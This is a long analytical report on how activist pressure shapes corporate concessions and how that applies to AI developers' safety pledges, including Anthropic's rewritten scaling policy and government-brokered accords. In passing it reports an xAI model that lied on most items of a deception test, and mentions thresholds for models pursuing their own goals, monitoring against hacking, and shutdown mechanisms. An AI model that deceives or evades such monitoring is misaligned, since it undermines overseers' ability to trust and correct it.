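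Groups also change as they get older. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026) studied 2,500 campaigns against American companies. Campaigns timed for a company's annual meeting won a lot of publicity but little immediate change. Campaigns launched before the meeting made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed and improved the companies' environmental and social performance. In the paper's model, a new group seeks publicity to build a reputation, which it later uses to win changes. An established group might therefore ask for more practical things than a new one, but the study measured the timing and results of campaigns, not how much groups asked for.

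### Companies that open the door

Shareholder proposals are better documented than boycotts because a company has to respond to them in public. When a shareholder proposes a social policy, the company can agree to it, put it to a vote at the annual meeting, or ask the regulator for permission to leave it off the ballot. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) collected these responses for 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, along with 210 boycotts, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. They scored each company's receptiveness from −1 (it tried to exclude every proposal) to 1 (it agreed to them all).

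Both ends of that scale attracted more pressure than the middle, as the raw averages per company per year show.

| How the company had responded | Boycotts | Social proposals from shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Receptive | 0.08 | 0.63 |

On these averages, receptive companies received about twice as many proposals as neutral ones, but fewer than half as many as companies that fought. McDonnell, Soule and King argue in *Taking Aim* (2017) that activists' motives should produce this pattern, because a receptive company looks like an easy win, a resistant one makes a good villain, and a neutral one offers neither. A developer that compared receptive companies only with neutral ones would conclude that it is safer to concede nothing, but it would conclude the opposite if it compared them only with resistant ones.

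The averages don't adjust for company size, and the neutral companies were smaller and less often in the news. The neutral group may also include companies that activists had never taken an interest in, which would make neutrality look safer than it is.

The 2015 study also found that companies facing more boycotts and proposals were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. McDonnell and colleagues think most companies did this to defend their image, and that it then changed how they behaved. A report gives outsiders facts to use against the company, and the directors on a committee will get the blame if something goes wrong.

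To test this, they paired each of 121 adoptions with a similar company that had been equally likely to adopt a report or committee that year but hadn't. After adoption, the adopters' score rose by 0.23 relative to the others. A company that had put all its proposals to a vote would gain about that much by agreeing to nearly half of them. A similar gap remained four years later. However, most of the gap arose because the comparison companies' scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' scores rose by less than 0.1. Adopting a report or committee seems mainly to have kept companies open to activists while similar companies became less open.

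To check whether the reports were simply concessions, the researchers looked for proposals that had asked for a report and found 194. Only three companies had first published a report in the year after such a request. Many of the other proposals asked companies that already published a report to put more in it. These are the closest the company studies come to observing escalation. They meet the tests of same matter and stronger demand, but the counts don't show whether the people asking for a longer report had earlier asked for a short one, so most of these cases would have to be classified as "unknown".

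McDonnell and colleagues also suggest that companies could regret their openness. They note claims that companies had begun excluding more shareholder proposals, and suggest that some may have been reacting to the surge of activism their earlier openness had encouraged. They didn't test this idea, but it resembles the ratchet effect.

Nike's history is more encouraging for activists. The company resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, arguing that it didn't own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it, Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited its factories more than 600 times over the next five years. It also started a yearly report and a board committee. Nike went on to accept all but two of the social proposals that its shareholders made over two decades, and worked with Greenpeace. Whatever further demands it faced, the company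 evidently didn't decide that its first concession had been a mistake.

### Making peace with one critic

A company can also respond to pressure by working with one of its critics. In 1990 McDonald's began a project with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, to cut waste from its restaurants, and waste fell by 30%. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe?*, the business scholar Kate Odziemkowska later looked for every such partnership between 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. She found 357, compared with more than 1,800 clashes.

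In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) used the same 136 groups and 600 companies to study whether a company's deal with one group makes others back off. A company faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from the wider movement if its partner was well connected, because such a partner could vouch for it to other groups. It also faced fewer if its partner had a reputation for confrontation and sincerity, because other groups take such a partner's willingness to work with a company as a sign that the company has something to offer. Criticism from outside the movement, including from the media, fell as well.

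The average effect looks modest. An earlier version of the study, *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), compared the four years before a partnership with the four years after it and found that clashes per company fell from 0.96 to 0.81, or about 16%. Results varied widely between companies. Other environmental groups challenged Coca-Cola about four times a year before it teamed up with Greenpeace on refrigeration, and about once every two years afterwards. The timber company Weyerhaeuser worked with two conservation groups and saw no drop.

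Companies often look for a partner just after activists have targeted them, when pressure is at its peak and likely to subside anyway. A before-and-after comparison will therefore make the partnership look more effective than it was. The 2024 study tried to correct for this by using differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to the level of conflict. Such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check, but the direction of the result did not change.

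Partnerships can also cost activist groups donations. After the BP oil spill of 2010, donations to groups that had worked with any oil or gas company fell by more than half, according to Rotman Insights Hub. A group that helps calm its movement risks losing supporters, and will want a concession big enough to justify that risk.

### The cage-free egg pledges

AI advocates most often cite the campaign for laying hens. Large farms kept most hens in small wire cages, and in the 2010s groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals asked restaurant chains, supermarkets and caterers to stop buying the eggs. The groups mostly left egg farmers alone, because a hamburger chain cares far more than a farmer about its public image.

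The groups divided the work. Some, such as Compassion in World Farming, advised companies in private. Others, including The Humane League, were ready to use petitions, protests and bad publicity when a company refused, though they didn't always need to. One advocate recalled that The Humane League's British branch won about 50 commitments in its first year with one employee, mostly by asking for something nobody had asked for before.

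A former Humane League campaigner later said that a company gives in when it expects resisting a campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the campaigners' demands. Switching to cage-free eggs took a few weeks or months and raised the price of one ingredient by a low double-digit percentage, so even a medium-sized campaign could cost a company more than the switch. Continuing the campaign after a company signed would have removed its main reason to agree, so campaigners had to offer to stop in return.

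Between 2015 and 2018, animal welfare campaigners won cage-free pledges from almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and caterers. Lewis Bollard, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, later counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animals in ten years. Of the companies whose cage-free deadline had passed, nearly 1,000, or 88%, had kept their promise, and well over 100 had not. Three quarters of the world's largest food companies were publishing their progress. Bollard's foundation paid for many of these campaigns, so he had an interest in the count. Several American states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in these years, so some companies would have had to change anyway.

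After the first pledges, the campaigners made several further demands, and the rule for escalation treats them differently.

After companies made pledges, groups pressed them to meet their deadlines and report on progress. Asking a company to meet a deadline it agreed to isn't an escalation, but demanding public reporting may be one if the original pledge didn't include it.

After winning cage-free pledges for particular countries, campaigners asked multinational companies to go cage-free everywhere, and about 150 agreed. For a company that had already granted the original request at home, this was a clear escalation, because the same groups were now asking for more of the same thing.

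Campaigners also asked food companies to change how chickens are raised for meat. The package, known in America as the Better Chicken Commitment, includes slower-growing breeds, more space and a less painful method of slaughter, so it requires far more of a company than the egg pledge. Whether it escalates the egg demand depends on whether the two count as the same matter. They could be considered separate because the egg pledge covers only eggs, and laying hens and chickens raised for meat are different birds, usually from different suppliers. A purchasing manager might still see an escalation, since both demands concern the treatment of chickens and come from the same people.

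The narrower reading seems better to me, because the wording of the original demand determines what a company agreed to. But the manager's view affects what happens next. If companies had come to see a pledge on eggs as the first of endless demands, they would probably have stopped signing. Instead they kept signing for years, and some promised to go cage-free worldwide. Bollard's figures leave out the companies that refused, so some may have been put off, but fear of later demands clearly didn't stop the campaign. Companies seem willing to keep making cheap concessions with a definite end, even when many further demands follow.

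### Copying the method in AI

In 2023 an advocate proposed that AI safety campaigners should learn from these results. Similar pressure had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs in America and had probably brought Starbucks into Fair Trade certification sooner. AI safety had expert groups advising policymakers and protest groups such as PauseAI demanding a halt, but it lacked organisations in between, with permanent staff to keep up steady pressure on particular companies. Since AI safety had more money than animal welfare but few experienced campaigners, the advocate suggested that AI groups pay to borrow campaigners from animal welfare groups.

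The former Humane League campaigner, who had left to work on this, doubted that the comparison would come out the same way for AI developers. Switching to better eggs costs a company a limited amount. A developer that accepts a safeguard its rivals don't may fall behind in the race to build a technology it expects to be enormously valuable, and that loss may have no limit. Google handled more than 90% of web searches, yet people inside the company were alarmed when Microsoft added a chatbot to its rival search engine. To win a costly safeguard, a campaign would have to threaten a comparable loss.

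The advocate replied that the race also makes developers easier to hurt. If a delay of a few months is ruinous, a campaign that threatens one is powerful. The campaigner accepted this and became less sure of the objection.

Both points can be right because developers' concessions vary so much in cost. A developer will refuse a safeguard that delays a release by three months unless the campaign threatens to cost it about as much as the delay would. Publishing test results, protecting whistleblowers or letting in an auditor need not delay anything, so the balance of costs is much closer to that in the egg campaigns. Campaigners can also choose which company to press. Evidence from anti-abortion boycotts suggests that boycotting everything one company sells works better than boycotting one product across all companies. The advocate therefore thought that Microsoft, with its many other products,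 might be easier to move over its chatbot than OpenAI, which had little else to boycott.

The campaigner's other worry was that AI advocates had nothing precise to ask for. Food companies readily promise to care about animal welfare but are much more reluctant to promise to meet a named standard by a certain date. In 2023, a demand for outside audits left open who the auditors would be, what they would check and which models they would examine. The chicken campaigns had faced the same problem because nobody yet knew which slower-growing breeds were best, so companies promised to use, by 2024, whichever breeds a certifying body approved once it had finished its research. The campaigner wanted a similar trusted body to approve methods of testing AI, so that developers could commit to tests that didn't exist yet. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because the Illinois audit law gives campaigners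 elsewhere an example to cite.

Another advocate went further and blamed the AI safety movement for being too friendly. The advocate argued that good relations with the movement had helped the companies grow, while advocates avoided confrontation for fear of losing access. Odziemkowska and McDonnell's results partly support this complaint, since a respected partner does seem to shield a company from other critics. The advocate saw a better example in the animal groups, which draft binding commitments and then increase the pressure for stricter ones, while colleagues keep talking to the companies in private.

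This call for escalation has the merit of being open, since a developer that signs knowing what will follow can't complain later that campaigners misled it. But it copies the later stages of the egg campaign and omits the stage that made companies sign, when campaigners stood down. Campaigners who announce that a stricter demand will follow every concession give a developer in Larkfield's position its best reason to refuse the first one.

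## How did advocates respond to the companies' pledges to pause?

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter asked every AI lab to stop training its largest models, Anthropic published the first scaling policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it would keep building more capable models but promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind them.

The policy required Anthropic to put stricter protections in place before going further if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL), described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above to define later. According to Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, Anthropic at first allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such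 as when a reckless rival was on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 imitators in all. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped rivals would match its policy, and that such policies would become an industry standard and then inform the law. Some of this happened. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice has a similar rule.

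### Two answers to the offer

Many people who feared AI accepted the policies as a workable form of pause. In Mowshowitz's account, they saw a compromise in which a company could acceptably carry on until it failed to meet its own conditions, and would then have to stop. Anthropic's staff encouraged this belief. When a critic complained that the policy left it unclear when the company would pause, and for how long, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause, so Habryka set up a prediction market on it. By April 2026 the market's estimate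 was about zero.

Other advocates never believed the companies' pledges. Yudkowsky says he had no faith in them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the fullest case against them in July 2024. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes their prediction that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Hermle and Leicht argued that a developer needs enormous amounts of computing power to keep up with its rivals, and that the investors and cloud companies that supply it won't keep paying for models the developer may refuse to release. Nobody outside the company can make it follow its own policy. Public anger seemed unlikely to do so either, since Meta had published no such policy at the time and hadn't visibly suffered for it. They also thought the policies did harm, because lawmakers might conclude that the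 companies had matters in hand, and a law based on a company's policy would start from the company's outline. So instead of asking for stricter pledges, they told advocates to pay much less attention to pledges and to work on legislation.

Companies began dropping the pledges within two years, as advocates had predicted. The advocates' worry about legislation is harder to judge. California and New York did pass laws, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says the voluntary policies were an attempt to make binding if-then rules more likely. But the laws let companies decide what goes in the frameworks they must publish and follow. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog called the Midas Project, points out that just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it. Its scaling policy, which promises more, stayed voluntary.

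### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times, according to its dated list of versions (Anthropic 2026). In October 2024 it admitted some small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3 protections, it decided that they didn't need to guard against sophisticated insiders.

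None of these changes removed the promise to pause, but Anthropic's models were getting close to one of the thresholds. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of this threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

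| Matter | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if it can't put adequate protections in place | Anthropic promises to delay only in cases that depend on its rivals |
| Theft of a model by hostile states | Anthropic must guard against it at a later threshold | Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against it |
| Protections for future models | Anthropic specifies them two levels ahead | Anthropic specifies them one level ahead |
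| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds: a junior researcher's work, then a dramatic speed-up of progress | One threshold, at the dramatic speed-up |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including models in use only inside the company and the reasons for going ahead |
| Goals | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals, which Anthropic calls non-binding |

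Anthropic kept all the protections it already had in use. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current form of its new terms tied to competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close behind. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies when every rival with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay until it does. If several companies are nearly level and one of them is careless, which looks like the most likely case, neither term applies and Anthropic has not promised to wait.

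Anthropic blamed the change partly on its thresholds, which had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, because better models had arrived by the time it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

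Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old rules discouraged honesty. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He says Anthropic didn't make unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure to hide an ability resembles the ratchet effect. Karnofsky also thinks companies shouldn't bind themselves when they know too little to choose the right promises. According to Gallagher, he helped design the original policy, though Mowshowitz notes that he didn't yet work at Anthropic when it made the promises.

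Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July 2026. In April it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even where its terms don't require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addressed Williams and Freund's objection that the new system relied largely on Anthropic reporting on itself. The July revision loosened one requirement, so that Anthropic now has to show a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

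### How critics judged it

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its pledge, because this seemed to make it more likely to release a dangerous model. They changed their minds after considering its alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exit clause when a pause came due. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and offer something else, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they argued that if promises fail because rivals won't match them, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. They also thought it could have made some easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff. And they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering more openness in return.

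Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the rules later. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that being right to break them didn't spare it the consequences. He said almost nobody, including those who want Anthropic to pause, was asking it to keep the old promise merely because it had made one. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, yet he called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. He still wanted it held to account for breaking its promise.

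Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas conceded that many employees in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He disputed that the policy had hurt the prospects for regulation. He also revealed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, more than a year before outsiders heard of it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

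Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes. They used 37 indicators, drawing on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers said that these three and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a sceptical panel might have graded differently. The timing of the changes doesn't show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were copying Anthropic, as Williams and Freund had feared they would.

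Companies can also avoid a rule without changing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher considers Anthropic's rewrite of its framework more important than either case, though not worse, because a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can't stop them from rewriting the frameworks first.

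### Who moved the goalposts?

The four-question rule doesn't support describing the whole episode as escalation by advocates, though a developer might say that Anthropic gave them a conditional pause and they went on complaining and asking for more. The Future of Life Institute had asked all labs to stop at once and got one company's promise to stop later under certain conditions, so it was repeating an unmet demand when it called for a halt again. Hermle and Leicht already wanted legislation before Anthropic changed anything important. Only people who accepted the compromise could have escalated, and the participants in the 2026 argument don't name anyone who accepted it and then asked for a stricter pause while it lasted.

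There is much better evidence that a developer withdrew a concession. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, the company dropped that description. Its defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that the exit clause made the promise conditional. But that clause applied only if a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross one first unless it has a clear lead.

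Anthropic withdrew its promise before ever having to pause, and its best defence is that circumstances had changed. For that defence to hold, its new facts have to be as specific, recent and relevant as those that advocates cite. The problem of blurry thresholds is specific, and Anthropic discovered it by running the tests, but it is more a reason to write better thresholds than to drop the pause. The shift in Washington towards competitiveness came after 2023 and is relevant to the pause, since Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in before the hardest thresholds arrived. The danger that careless rivals would set the pace was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

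The second reading is wrong on one point, because few of these critics asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. Some wanted it to admit that it had broken its word, and others wanted it to say loudly that competition was forcing it to do unsafe things and that only governments could help. Someone who was content with voluntary policies in 2023 and now asks for binding law is demanding more. But that demand follows the loss of a concession, which the rule for escalation doesn't cover.

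Anthropic also changed the thresholds themselves, which fits the reviewers' finishing-line metaphor more literally. It removed the threshold set at the level of a junior researcher as its models were approaching it. In July it specified that AI progress at a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count as crossing the remaining threshold, even if AI tools were keeping that pace far higher than it would otherwise be. This could have put the threshold out of reach. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration commits Anthropic to outside review and to work on security and monitoring, but does not by itself commit it to a pause.

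### What later promises were worth

Within days of the rewrite, Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to its new reports. Habryka objected, and Mowshowitz proposed "intending" instead, writing that from then on the company had made no commitments, only statements of intent. Some people had earlier understood from Anthropic's staff that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they heard that it had never promised that. Ruben Bloom, who had been told in 2022 to worry less because of that understanding, pointed out that the scaling policy had then become the new reason for reassurance.

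Anthropic has kept several of the smaller promises that replaced the pause. It launched its planned security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic set these goals itself and meant them to be achievable, so they are an easier test than a pause.

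Outside review is a better test because Anthropic doesn't write the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Readers couldn't have learned these findings from Anthropic's report alone. They still can't check the November declaration, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts of what its future models will do.

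On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down without any general promise to do so. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step and not a response to any incident. Amodei had proposed pacing in September, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks matters when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is a short delay to one training run and probably doesn't meet his condition. It does count against the view that Anthropic would never slow down once the pledge had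 gone.

### Does promising more bring more criticism?

A reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for laughing at safety. The complaint has plenty of anecdotal support and fits the finding that companies with good reputations attract more boycotts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by November 2026 Anthropic was losing allies that had helped to make it. That month, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (writing as So8res, 2026) judged the company against its own leaders' beliefs.

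In October the advocate Nathan Calvin had listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting Anthropic, along with its spending on computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei answered by listing costly steps the company had taken, such as strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Anthropic attracts criticism like Calvin's partly because it responds to critics. Nobody seems to have counted criticism of each developer, so the attention Anthropic gets could also reflect its size, or that many of its critics know people who work there.

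A promise to pause can bring a company goodwill as well as criticism. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gains 4 units of goodwill from recruits and critics by promising to pause if its safeguards fall behind, but would lose the equivalent of 20 by actually pausing. If it sees only a one in ten chance of having to pause, its expected loss is 2, so it can make the promise sincerely. Once the chance passes one in five, the promise is no longer worth making.

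When Larkfield has to decide whether to pause, it will compare the 20 it would lose by pausing with the damage from the outcry if it breaks its promise. It will break the promise whether that damage is 2 or 6. But the difference matters to a company that is still deciding whether to make such a promise and expects to have to break it. If the damage would be 2, the company still comes out ahead by promising and reneging, but if it would be 6, the company does better to promise nothing. Harsher criticism therefore discourages empty promises without making anyone pause, unless it can do as much damage as the pause itself. Larkfield might lose only 1 by publishing a Risk Report, so a promise to publish one is worth keeping even under the milder outcry. Anthropic's record since February follows the same pattern.

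The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem by grading every company on the same indicators, so a company can't escape a bad mark by promising nothing. Anthropic still came first after dropping its pledge. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and all three had ignored the institute's survey. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt and inspect.

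## How were the pledges brokered by governments received?

Anthropic wrote its scaling policy alone and could change it without anyone else's agreement. Governments have also persuaded groups of developers to sign joint safety pledges. The four main sets date from July 2023 (the White House), May 2024 (a summit in Seoul), September 2026 (the White House) and November 2026 (Paris). None includes a penalty for companies that break their pledges.

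### What the companies signed

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the first set of pledges with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple a year later. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The pledges usually used the word "commit", but what the companies committed to was often vague, as in "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

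The Seoul text was stricter. Sixteen companies signed it, and four joined later. Each said it "will" assess a model's risks before releasing it and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The scaling policies contain the same conditional pause, but no company can revise the Seoul text by itself. Each company chooses its own thresholds, though, so it can still change what the promise means. The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and about a dozen had done so by that March.

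President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
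4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the American committee that vets foreign investments examined the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly. The negotiator would have struck out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. But the pact's last lines are firmer, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signatories adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

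The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Early reports listed six governments and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting their models down, even during training. They qualify their support for outside testing, offering it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that allows no outside testing today could take this as permission to continue.

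| Pledge | Who signed | Main wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | "commit", often to something vague | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20 companies in the end | "will" | A published safety framework by February 2025 |
| Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | "should", then "are committed to" | None until December 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies, with six to nine governments | "commit", with "where appropriate" | None |

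Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all four pledges. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the Accord.

### How well did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each taken from the original wording. For each company and test, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

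The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 had published nothing that counted. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. All 16 had reported what their models could do, but companies would do that anyway to attract customers. The best average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, is inflated because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

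A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because the companies had never agreed to publish evidence except on public reporting. Some also have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Readers also can't tell from the scores which of these things the companies would have done without any pledge.

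Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they had done about each promise. The signatories of the Accord and the Paris Call didn't promise such a report.

### The campaign over Google DeepMind's testing

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a longer one at the end of April. PauseAI said this broke the promise Google had made in Seoul. On 30 June about 60 protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that PauseAI's British branch had organised. It asked Google to say when it considers a model "deployed", to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to disclose which outsiders test each model and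 when.

PauseAI was asking for much less than the halt it usually demands. It mostly wanted Google to keep the commitments it had already signed, so the campaign was not an escalation under the four-question rule. The request for a fixed timetable went slightly further, since the Seoul text has no date for publishing test results. One PauseAI volunteer later cited the campaign as evidence that protesters don't treat the companies as faceless villains, because the organisers had thought about how Google DeepMind's staff would feel.

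Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It didn't say whether the institute had access to the model before its public release, which was the point in dispute.

The pledge's loose wording helped Google. Signatories had to assess risks before deployment, but they only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Google could also argue that an experimental release wasn't yet a deployment. PauseAI's complaint about late publication was therefore stronger than its complaint about outside testing. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it announced that it had given the institute early access. PauseAI's campaign may have contributed, but Google had other reasons too, since its rivals were already giving the institute early access.

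### What people said about the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Many of the first reactions that Nautilus collected were scornful. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, thought the signatories were really agreeing not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that the companies could define safety for themselves and would face no consequences for breaking their commitments. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. Marcus also noticed that the text leaves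 out pacing, which several of the same company heads had endorsed two weeks earlier.

The law required any agreement made by the former investment negotiator's team to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord leaves all of that for others to arrange. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

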